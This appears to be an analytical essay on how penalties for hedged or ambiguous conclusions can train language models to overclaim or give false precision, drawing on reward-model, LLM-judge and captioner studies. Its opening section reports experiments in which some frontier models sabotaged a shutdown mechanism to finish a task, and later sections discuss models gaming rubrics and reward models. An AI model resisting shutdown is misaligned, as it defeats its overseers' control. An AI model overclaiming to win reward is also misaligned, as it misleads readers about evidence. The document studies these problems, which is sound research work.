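# Overclaiming and false precision when graders penalize ambiguous research conclusions

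## Why graders penalize ambiguous conclusions, and what can go wrong

Developers train language models partly by grading what the models write. A grader is any person or model whose score helps to train an AI system or select its output. An ambiguity penalty is a deduction for text that is hedged, vague or open to more than one reading. Many graders penalize ambiguous conclusions, and in research they have good reason to, because readers learn nothing from a conclusion that fits every possible result, and a model that scores well with such conclusions will write more of them.

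Evidence often leaves a question open, and a writer who loses marks for saying so can easily avoid the penalty in two ways. One is overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion more strongly or more generally than the evidence supports. The other is false precision, which means giving a number, range or detail that is more exact than the evidence supports.

### One finding, four write-ups

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen language models a simple task and found that several sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish the task. This has at least two possible explanations. The models may have reasoned that they couldn't finish the task after being shut down, and acted on that. If so, we should expect to see the same reasoning elsewhere, because it applies to almost any goal (the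 literature calls this instrumental convergence). Or perhaps the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which took priority.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence that AI models resist shutdown. A plain request to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown outranked every other instruction cut its resistance to 2%. A DeepMind team then eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down. These results fit the explanation that the instructions were unclear, but they don't rule out self-preservation, because a model that reasons its way to self-preservation and also obeys firm orders would behave the same way. Thorstad grants that some systems resist shutdown in some situations,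 but declines to go much further because the evidence comes from one task with no serious harm at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance was in one model.

Now suppose an AI research assistant has to write the conclusion. Here are four invented versions.

- *Undecided:* "Either explanation may be right. Clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, which both would predict. A test in which no instruction competes with the shutdown request, and training alone supplies the goal, would help to separate them."
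- *Equivocal:* "The results confirm that shutdown behaviour deserves serious attention, and that the way models receive their instructions matters a great deal."
- *Verdict:* "Frontier models resist shutdown because they reason their way to self-preservation."
- *Exact number:* "The probability that self-preservation explains the resistance is 37.5%."

The undecided version is a claim of underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more explanations and does not show which is correct. This claim is definite, and a critic could refute it by pointing to an experiment that distinguishes between them. A vague conclusion, by contrast, is worded too loosely for any result to count against it.

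The equivocal version gains approval by being vague. A reader who fears power-seeking AI takes the first half as support, and a reader who blames bad prompts takes the second. Equivocation is wording chosen so that readers with opposed views each take it as support, though the choice need not be deliberate. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the use of terms whose conflicting readings appeal to different audiences, defines this practice by its foreseeable effects and the incentives that reward it. That approach suits a trained model, since training can favour wording that pleases everyone whether or not anything in the model intends it.

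A hedge is wording that marks uncertainty about a claim, such as "probably" or "may". A grader that counts hedges will penalize the undecided version for containing one, even though it is honest, and pass the evasive, equivocal version because it has none.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, built a measure for laws and policies that comes closer to the real difference. They ask a panel of readers whether a text permits or prohibits each of several concrete cases. If x is the panel's average answer, from 0 for "prohibits" to 1 for "permits", the case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. The score divides exactly into two parts, one from readers who are individually unsure what the text implies and one from readers who contradict each other. In research conclusions, plain vagueness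 should show up mostly in the first part and equivocation in the second. Dong and colleagues also tried the shortcut of asking an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses) how ambiguous each text was. The judge failed to distinguish texts whose decisive wording hid real disagreement from texts built the opposite way.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, provides terms for assessing the verdict. Evidence "licenses" some claims and not others, and a writer overclaims when a claim needs more support than it has. An unlicensed claim can still be true. The self-preservation verdict could turn out to be right, but current evidence doesn't license it or the opposite verdict that bad prompts explain everything. Li breaks a claim into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary and a status (possible, supported, demonstrated), and a writer can overreach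 on any of them. "Frontier models", for instance, extends the boundary well past thirteen models on one task. Li also counts what a title or abstract implies, so a careful sentence under a sensational headline can still overclaim. Li calls the remedy calibration, and simply adding cautious words doesn't achieve it. Calibration more often has a narrower meaning, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true.

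The 72% for Grok 4 comes from counting runs, so its precision is meaningful, but nothing in the experiments measured 37.5%. "Perhaps a third" would have been an honest report of somebody's belief. Ranges can also be falsely precise if they are too narrow, which can be checked by measuring coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value.

An ambiguity penalty does not apply to a sentence that states a figure such as 37.5%, because the sentence has only one reading. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) documents a similar case. The benchmark poses questions that the available evidence cannot answer, and tests whether machine-written rubrics (lists of criteria with points attached) reward an answer that admits this. Under one such rubric, an answer asserting a probability of exactly 0.0% earned 64 more points than the honest one. This single example shows that the failure can happen,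 but gives little evidence of how often.

### How the scores reach the model

In each round of a typical training run, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high scorers more likely. People are too slow to score everything, so developers often use an LLM judge or a reward model, which is a model trained on human choices to score responses. Either way, the model is trained on a number, usually without the reason for it. If a grader marks down one answer for equivocating and gives full marks to another that states only a verdict, training reinforces stating only a verdict, whatever the grader intended.

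Rubrics also tend to reward what an answer includes more than what it avoids. In the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% for avoiding something. One reason is that rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention, but not all the ways it might be overconfident or subtly false. "States a clear conclusion" is easy to put in a rubric, while "Claims no more than these experiments support" requires the grader to work out what the experiments support.

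There are still reasons to dislike hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) added an explicit ambiguity penalty to a training run because a model could game its judge by hedging systematically. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that expert advice can do harm by inducing unwarranted confidence or by being so hesitant that other people's overstated claims displace it.

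Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, gives graders an extra reason for suspicion because its experts disagree so much. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals and estimated how often they would agree on which of two was better. Before discussion the figure was 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for judgments held with strong confidence after discussion, and to 77% on a final set of 92 pairs filtered for clear differences in score. Some disagreements came from misreading, but others were about whether a technique would work at all. Baig and colleagues studied proposals rather than conclusions and didn't sort their raters by school of thought, but it would be surprising if researchers agreed much more about conclusions.

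Suppose half of a panel's raters come from each of two rival schools, and each rater gives 1 to a conclusion that seems to support their own view and 0 to one that opposes it. A conclusion that clearly favours one school averages 0.5, while an equivocal one that both schools can read as support averages 1. Bridging-based ranking, an obvious fix for factional grading, makes this worse. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes this method, which favours statements that people on opposite sides endorse. (Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, works on a related principle.) One version ranks each statement by the agreement it gets from its least favourable group, so the one-sided conclusion would score 0 and the equivocal one would still score 1.

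The most direct evidence goes against this theory. Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous policy statements to win broader support, tested this on two large public discussions, and found no such relationship. If anything, ambiguity softened strong agreement without converting opponents. This should lower one's confidence that equivocation wins approval. It is less clear by how much, because people wrote those statements without a training algorithm rewarding whatever pleased both sides, and people may read a policy they have to live under more closely than the last paragraph of a paper. Still, a grader who penalizes ambiguity accepts the penalty's drawbacks to prevent a tactic that may be less effective than it looks.

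### When a verdict pays

A small model gives an idea of the size of that cost. Let p be the probability that a verdict is right, and d the chance that a checker catches an error if there is one. The verdict earns 1 point unless a checker finds it wrong, which happens with probability d(1 − p) and costs c points. Writing "undecided" costs h points, so h = 0 means no ambiguity penalty. A caught error forfeits the point and c more, so the verdict's expected score is 1 − d(1 − p)(1 + c). This beats −h, and the verdict pays, when

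1 − p < (1 + h) / (d(1 + c)).

If c = 3, checkers catch every error, and "undecided" carries no penalty, then the right-hand side is 1/4 and a verdict needs p above 0.75. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a corresponding rule: tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A threshold of 0.75 gives a deduction of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). The paper also shows that abstaining is never the best choice under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, where a blank and an error both earn zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews gave no credit for "I don't know".

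Now vary the penalty and the rate of checking, keeping c = 3.

| Share of errors caught (d) | Cost of "undecided" (h) | A verdict pays when |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | p is above 0.75 |
| All | 1 | p is above 0.5 |
| Half | 0 | p is above 0.5 |
| Half | 1 | p is above 0 |
| A fifth | 0 | always |

With only two explanations, any lean toward one of them clears a bar of 0.5. A writer who thinks self-preservation is 60% likely expects a score of −0.6 for giving that verdict under full checking. With no penalty, "undecided" scores 0 and is the better choice. With a one-point penalty, "undecided" scores −1, so the writer does better by giving the verdict, even though the evidence and the writer's opinion of it are the same.

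The lower rows are more worrying because halving the rate of checking lowers the bar exactly as much as a full-point ambiguity penalty does. When checkers catch only a fifth of errors, even a verdict that is certain to be wrong earns an average of 0.2 points, so a grader who never penalizes hedging will still train a model to overclaim. A developer who removes the penalty but leaves the checking unchanged may therefore see little improvement.

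One fifth is an arbitrary figure, but there are reasons to expect a low one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) count drawing conclusions from alignment evidence as a "fuzzy" task, one that lacks clear criteria and on which reasonable experts disagree. They argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, d falls as training goes on, and a penalty that worked at the start may stop working later.

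The exact number scores best in this model. No single outcome can show that 37.5% was wrong, so d is close to zero and the point is nearly safe. Graders can score stated probabilities when they have the right answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. But graders don't have a right answer for an open research question.

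A grader can compensate for a low d by raising the penalty for a caught error or by giving credit for "undecided". In theory, if a fifth of errors are caught, raising c to 19 restores the 0.75 bar. Keeping c at 3 and giving 0.8 points for "undecided" also restores it, but then a model can collect 0.8 on every question without reading the evidence. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, study the human version of this problem. In their model, even good experts avoid admitting ignorance when they have reputations to protect, and checking whether their predictions came true doesn't fully fix this. Their remedy is to check the problem itself, particularly whether anyone could have answered it. For research conclusions, this would mean crediting "undecided" only where the evidence really is undecided, which requires a fuller grading scheme when raters disagree about that too.

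This model is an illustration, and its thresholds are not estimates. It assumes that the writer knows p, but an overconfident writer will issue too many verdicts even when the penalties are well set. It has only three outcomes, so it penalizes a slightly overstated claim as much as a wild one, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework. It also leaves out reputation, except for any effects included in c and h. Perhaps the largest omission is that its checkers never mark a correct verdict wrong. A rater from a rival school may do so, and the more often that happens, the lower the expected score for any verdict and the stronger the incentive to equivocate.

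## How reward models, LLM judges and people score hedged answers

In the small model above, h = 0 stood for a grader with no ambiguity penalty, but a real grader may penalize hedging by default. If a reward model already gives higher scores to answers that sound sure, training with it discourages hedging even when the developer adds no penalty, and any penalty the developer does add makes the existing one bigger. Most of the evidence suggests that automated graders already favor answers that sound sure. The evidence about people is more mixed.

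### Reward models prefer a direct wrong answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard leaderboard. They began with how an unbiased reward model should behave on questions it is able to answer. Write r for the reward, C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and U for an added expression of uncertainty. Then

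r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I).

A direct correct answer ranks first because it needed no hedge, and a direct incorrect answer ranks last because it gives no warning that it is wrong. Fein and colleagues added uncertainty by changing only the opening words, from "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four sets with known answers, including school mathematics and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

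The table gives results before and after a correction. The two middle columns are for MMLU, and the last column averages all four sets.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers hedged right answer to direct wrong answer | Points of accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
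| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 55.6% → 79.9% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 30.9% → 78.2% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 56.8% → 81.3% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 37.6% → 48.9% | 46.0% → 50.5% | 9.4 → −3.6 |

When both answers are wrong, an unbiased reward model would favour the hedged one. Before the correction, all five models usually favoured the direct one, except the AllenAI model on one of the four question sets. The comparison between a hedged right answer and a direct wrong one matters more for research, and there hedging lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. On the school mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B picked the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

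The correction changes a reward model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before producing a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers and for direct answers separately, then used the difference between the two averages as a "direction" that represents hedging. They removed that component from each answer's activations before the answer was scored. This nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, and the average score on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

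The correction also made the reward for confidence depend more on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the plain answers correctly, it originally preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time. Where it ranked them wrongly, it still did so 98.6% of the time, so it rewarded a confident tone in both cases. After the correction, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%.

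The same method can apparently also remove useful information about confidence. In a second test, Fein and colleagues labelled correct and incorrect answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured how well each reward model's preferred label correlated with correctness. Before any directions were removed, the highest correlation was 0.35. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13.

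None of this tests research conclusions directly. The ideal ordering assumes that one of the answers is correct and that the reward model can recognise it, so it leaves out the answer that the evidence is inconclusive. Fein and colleagues also didn't train a language model against the corrected scores, so it's unclear whether the correction would produce better-placed hedges or just more of them.

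### LLM judges mark down the same content

Some LLM judges are more likely to reject a correct answer when it is hedged, even if they are given a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER, in which each judge saw a question, a reference answer and an AI system's answer, and decided whether the AI's answer was correct. When judging correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o marked 92.7% as correct when they were plain and 73.7% when they contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

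With GPT-4o as judge, hedges raised the share of wrong answers rejected from 82.1% to 88.6%, as one would expect if they push the judge towards "incorrect" whatever the content. Hedges could also reverse which model won a comparison. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of its contests against a weaker model, but only 22.8% after the experimenters added hedges to its answers.

Those judges are old, and Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, found the same tendency in a different setting. Seven language models played the interviewer and scored answers to job-interview questions on a five-point scale. Every question had a hedged answer and a confident one with the same content. The hedged answers averaged 2.610 and the confident ones 3.276, which makes the hedged score about 20% lower. (The abstract's figure of 25.6% takes the gap as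 a share of the hedged score.)

A developer reading the judges' written reasons would not have noticed the problem. The judges cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and in 53 of 66 confident ones, as if the substance were at fault. Job interviews are probably a harsh test, though, since interviewers often want confidence for its own sake. Kharchenko and colleagues point out that hedging has a recognised use in scientific writing.

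JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark from Zhou, Huang and colleagues' *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), measures how much an assertive tone sways judges of longer answers. They started with pairs of responses that people had ranked, then rewrote the better response to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so. They kept the 351 pairs in which a strong model judged that the better response was still better. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting.

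That share was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 35.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 68.4% for Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned for judging. Seven reward models ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%. The low figures may overstate the bias, because the score ignores choices that went from wrong to right. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so a fair number of its changes look like noise.

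The 6.3% score seems hard to reconcile with the earlier results, because it belongs to Skywork-Llama-8B, the same reward model that lost 27.1 points of accuracy to a hedge in the tests by Fein and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that Fein and colleagues used single-sentence answers, with little to grade except the tone and a bare claim, while Zhou and colleagues used full responses that clearly differed in quality. An explicit "I'm not entirely sure" may also affect scores more than a generally timid style does. A research conclusion is long enough to offer other things to grade, but its quality is often hard to see, so it isn't obvious which result applies better.

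### A hedge can be fair evidence of error

Graders who mark down hedges may be drawing a reasonable inference, because a hedge gives a grader who can't check the answer some evidence that it is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of language models' wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Of the answers with a hedge, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of those without one.

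These rates give a rough idea of how much a hedge should count against an answer. Suppose a grader sees two answers, knows that exactly one is right, and notices that only one is hedged. If hedges in the two answers are independent, the probability that only the right answer is hedged is 0.111 × 0.753, or about 0.084. The probability that only the wrong answer is hedged is 0.247 × 0.889, or about 0.220, which is 2.6 times as high. The grader should therefore pick the hedged answer only if they were more than about 72% sure it was right before considering the hedge.

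On this account, the discount should be largest when a grader knows least and disappear when the grader has the correct answer. People in the EMBER study behaved this way. Given the reference answer, they accurately judged 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. But GPT-4o also had the reference answer and still lost 19 points on hedged answers, so the inference can't justify its penalty.

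The inference also depends on the hedges being spontaneous. Once training rewards a model for dropping hedges, the lack of one is little evidence of whether the answer is right. It was already weak evidence, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no hedge.

Treating a hedge as a sign of error is mostly a mistake when a research conclusion is undecided. A hedge on a factual question usually means that the model doesn't know something other people know. But in the undecided write-up of the shutdown experiments, the finding is that either explanation may be right, and a grader who takes that as a sign of error has misread it.

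### People react less consistently

Reward models learn from human raters' choices. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the human preference data used for this training. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts slightly more often than emphatically certain ones, so the data contain a bias against expressing uncertainty but no preference for emphatic certainty. A reward model showed the same pattern.

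In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors and rate quality. The researchers also checked a subset carefully themselves for comparison. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive text. They reported more errors in the cautious text than in ordinary output, although the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

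Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may also come across as assertive. The effect on error-spotting is more worrying for overclaiming, because a confident tone lowers d, the chance in the earlier model that a checker catches an error, and also lets the writer avoid the penalty for hedging.

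A larger, later analysis found almost no penalty for cautious wording. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to AI responses in 2023. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for length, formatting and the model that wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation in caution and caveat phrases was associated with a difference of 0.05 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same increase in refusals and AI disclaimers was associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

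People seem to tolerate a caveat attached to an answer but dislike getting no answer, which may be the most useful finding about human raters for a grader of research. Hosking and colleagues found something similar. Of ten kinds of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall quality ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. "The evidence does not decide between these explanations" is an answer, but a hurried rater could easily mistake it for a refusal. Saying which test would settle the question, as the undecided write-up does, might help.

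People can also make good use of hedges that appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a user study in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's answers. When the experimenters hedged every wrong answer and no correct ones, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the system placed its own hedges, 69% of them were on wrong answers. Acceptance of the correct answers it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, though this drop was not statistically significant. Misplaced hedges may therefore lead even readers who respond sensibly to hedges to reject correct answers.

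Few of these raters were experts, and none judged research conclusions. Experienced alignment researchers, who often disagree about what good work looks like, might be more or less tolerant of hedging.

### Vague text can escape the penalty

Reward models often prefer vague answers to detailed ones, so graders don't simply dislike unclear text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, and told a language model to write two answers of roughly equal length to each. One went into depth on the most relevant point, and the other touched on many points without detail. Four reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. LLM judges also favoured vague answers more than people did.

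An example on exercise shows what "vague" means here. The specific answer is that regular exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Neither is hedged, and if anything the vague one sounds more certain, because nobody would dispute it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to disprove.

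The size of this effect is uncertain for two reasons. The human judges for the vague pairs were three of the paper's authors, because the questions needed specialist knowledge, and they knew what the study was about. The rewriting instructions also asked for a wider range of topics, so the reward models may have rewarded coverage rather than vagueness itself. That would fit with rubrics that give most of their weight to what an answer includes. Either way, a model can earn the reward by covering more topics while committing to less.

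The two biases are compatible because doubt and vagueness are separate properties of a text. A hedged answer can still make an exact claim ("I'm not sure, but the answer is 53"), and a vague one can claim very little without expressing any doubt. A grader that reacts to surface wording will mark down the hedged answer for "I'm not sure" and find nothing to object to in the vague one.

At least one grader, an older Skywork reward model, appears in both lines of evidence. It was among the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for vagueness, though they report the 61% only as an average. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, an assertive tone reversed 21.6% of its correct choices, and needless specifics, such as extra decimal places, reversed 18.3%. The model probably rewards whatever looks informative, including both broad coverage and exact figures, rather than vagueness and precision for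 their own sake.

### What an undiscriminating penalty would do

The shutdown write-ups from the previous section show the difference between doubt and lack of commitment. The "doubtful and vague" entry below is new.

| | Commits to a claim that evidence could refute | Commits to almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows doubt** | "Either explanation may be right", with a test that would help to separate them | "Various factors may perhaps play some role" |
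| **Shows no doubt** | "Frontier models resist shutdown because they reason their way to self-preservation" | "The results confirm that shutdown behaviour deserves serious attention" |

A grader who wants to stop equivocation should penalize vague text (the right-hand column). A penalty that counts hedge phrases, like the one in *ClaimDiff-RL*, instead applies to text that expresses doubt (the top row), so it misses vague text that expresses none.

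The existing biases make this worse. Suppose a reward model already takes half a point off an undecided conclusion without being told to. If every error is caught and loses 3 points, a verdict then scores better on average than "undecided" when the writer is more than 62.5% sure of it, instead of the 75% the designer intended. If the designer adds a one-point penalty for ambiguity, "undecided" loses 1.5 points in total and the threshold falls to 37.5%. With only two explanations, a writer who thought them equally likely would then score better on average by picking one. The half point is invented, because no study has measured this deduction for research conclusions, but the two deductions would add up in the same way at any size.

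A model trained with a penalty for ambiguous conclusions can raise its score without better evidence in two ways. It can replace an undecided conclusion with a verdict, or it can delete the hedges and make the claim so general that nobody objects. The penalty was meant to prevent such vague claims, and a reward model that favors broad statements may give them an extra bonus. Which one a model learns would depend on how often checkers catch wrong verdicts. Better checking makes verdicts riskier, and if "undecided" is still penalized, the model could become vaguer instead of more honest.

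Asking an LLM judge to "penalize ambiguity", without giving it a list of phrases to penalize, might avoid the crudest mistakes, but the judge's own response to hedges would still affect its scores. Such a judge can also fail to tell which wording conceals real disagreement, as Dong and colleagues found with policy texts.

Developers can correct the two biases separately. The correction by Fein and colleagues removes a signal for hedging but does not target vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on 1,000 extra pairs in which the losing answer had been made vague. This cut the preference for vague answers by about 30 points and disagreement with people by about 23, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. Neither group tried both corrections on the same reward model, so fixing one bias might still strengthen the other.

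## An ambiguity penalty in training an image captioner

*ClaimDiff-RL* trained a model to write long image descriptions with an explicit ambiguity penalty and measured what changed. This setting favours such a penalty because a judge can check claims against the image. If the penalty caused overclaiming even here, it would be hard to trust in other settings.

The developers started with Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model that reads images and text, and fine-tuned it on two million images captioned by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They then trained it further on 10,000 images, with Gemini scoring eight of the model's captions for each image.

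A good caption has to be both true and complete, and a single overall score is a poor measure of both. When Gemini scored each caption from 0 to 10, the captioner soon made fewer false claims, but partly by writing shorter captions that left more out. The main method therefore has the judge assess each claim separately.

### Scoring a caption claim by claim

The judge gets the image, the captioner's text and a reference caption that Gemini wrote. It lists the differences between the two captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs, and checks each one against the image. Either caption can be right, or both, or neither, so the judge uses the reference to find details to check, not as an answer key. The judge also rates the severity of each error. False claims and wrong counts are major (weight 1.6), missing details are medium (1.25), and style faults are minor (1).

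Let D be the number of differences, E_A the total weight of the captioner's errors, and E_B the total weight of the reference's errors. With these weights, the reward is

R = 1/2 − (E_A − E_B) / (3.2 × D),

kept between 0 and 1. A caption as good as the reference earns 0.5. Suppose the judge lists five differences, and finds one major and one medium error in the captioner's text and one medium error in the reference. Then E_A is 2.85, E_B is 1.25, and the reward is 0.4.

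### Why "red or orange" could pay

Suppose the captioner can't distinguish whether an awning is red or orange. Writing "red" is a major error if the awning is orange. Leaving the colour out is probably a medium error if the reference includes it. "A red or orange awning" might count as neither error, since one of the two colours is right.

The judge's instructions try to prevent this. Where the image clearly shows one colour, "A or B" and "possibly A" count as errors, just as a wrong colour would. Where the image itself is unclear, the judge should accept the doubt. But a judge can miss a hedge or be too generous about what is unclear, so the developers added a penalty that needs no judgment at all:

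R ← R × exp(−c × max(0, n_amb − n_free)).

Here n_amb is the number of hedging phrases in the caption, n_free is the number allowed without penalty, and c is 0.1. The caption is allowed one phrase for every 90 words, rounded down, so a typical caption of 150 to 300 words is allowed one to three. One excess phrase leaves about 90% of the reward, two leave 82% and five leave 61%.

A program counts the phrases by matching them against a fixed list. The list covers expressions of doubt such as "possibly", "seems" and "might be", approximations such as "about" and "roughly", alternatives between two objects, colours or numbers, and admissions such as "hard to tell". A filter excludes some ordinary uses of "or", but the paper describes none for "around", so "a fence around the garden" may well count as a hedge.

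This count doesn't depend on the image, so a photograph taken in fog gets the same quota of hedges as one taken in full sun, although an honest caption of the first would need more. The list also encourages false precision. "About 40 people" counts as a hedge, so once a caption has used up its quota, "43 people" scores better unless the judge counts the crowd.

The penalty for an excess hedge can be nearly as large as the penalty for a false claim. At a reward of 0.5, the first excess hedge lowers the reward by about 0.048. One more false claim lowers it by 0.5/D, which is 0.1 if the judge has listed five differences and 0.05 if it has listed ten. When a detail is unclear and the judge would accept a hedge, a captioner over its quota may therefore do better to guess. With five differences, guessing is better whenever the judge has less than about a 48% chance of marking the guess wrong. With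 ten, the threshold is 95%, so guessing is almost always better than hedging. The formula thus gives the captioner an incentive to overclaim, at least in captions that have used up their quota.

### What the penalty changed

The hedging rates come from the paper's test of the penalty, and the other no-penalty figures come from its comparison of severity weights. Both the test and the comparison use the reward described above.

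| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases per 100 words | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Errors per caption in excess of the reference caption's | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The first three rows come from 160 images with captions written by people. A hallucination here is a claim that the image contradicts. The last row comes from a separate set of 3,000 images, with Gemini's captions as the reference.

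Hedging fell by roughly half, from about four phrases to about two in a 250-word caption. Two is also the number allowed without penalty at that length, so the captioner may have learned to hedge up to the limit and little further. The average doesn't show whether the remaining hedges were in the captions that needed them.

The 160 captions contained 243 hallucinations instead of 256, a change too small to mean much. The paper gives no margin of error, but if hallucinations vary between captions about as much as random counts do, the standard error of the difference is around 0.14 per caption, which is larger than the 0.08 difference itself. A rise of more than about 0.2 per caption looks unlikely on these figures, but a smaller one remains possible. The increase in missing facts, about six in total, is no more informative.

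The result in the last row is harder to attribute to chance, because it covers nearly twenty times as many images and worsened by almost a third. It counts errors of every kind, so the increase need not consist of false claims. But it probably uses the training judge's definition of an error, which includes needless hedges. If so, other errors rose by enough to outweigh the drop in hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* concludes that the penalty is a targeted safeguard against hedging. The first row supports that, but the last row suggests that the penalty also increased other errors, which the paper doesn't discuss.

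Changing the severity weights affected false claims much more than the ambiguity penalty did. When all errors had the same weight, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, they averaged 1.32 and 0.92. A developer who worries that an ambiguity penalty will cause overclaiming could therefore also penalize false claims more heavily, though the model would then leave out more facts.

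### Why false claims did not clearly rise

Many of the hedges were probably unnecessary. If the picture plainly shows a bicycle, changing "what appears to be a bicycle" to "a bicycle" improves the caption without making it less true. The captioner had the same image as the judge, so it often had enough information to replace a hedge with a correct claim.

The judge could also check each guess against the image, so wrong guesses were risky and d in the earlier model was high. Three human experts reviewed about 300 of the labels that Gemini gave to claims and omissions in the evaluation, and found 87% of them correct. Omissions counted as errors too, so the design penalized hedging, wrong guesses and leaving things out. An ambiguity penalty alone would have covered only hedging.

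Part of the reassuring result, though, comes from the evaluation not counting a claim as a hallucination when the image couldn't settle it. For example, a photograph might show a woman in a white coat, with nothing else to indicate her job. If the penalty turns "possibly a doctor" into "a doctor", the caption now overclaims, but the count stays the same because the image doesn't contradict it. *ClaimDiff-RL* itself describes the count as a conservative estimate of unsupported content. Leaving out these claims is the experiment's biggest gap in testing whether an ambiguity penalty causes overclaiming, since they are exactly the claims an honest writer would hedge.

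The paper also doesn't compare the accuracy of exact counts with and without the penalty. On a public captioning benchmark, the score for counting objects rose from 44.1 before reinforcement learning to 49.8 after it. The model tested after reinforcement learning was probably trained with the penalty, so there is no sign that counting collapsed, but the improvement could have come from any part of the training.

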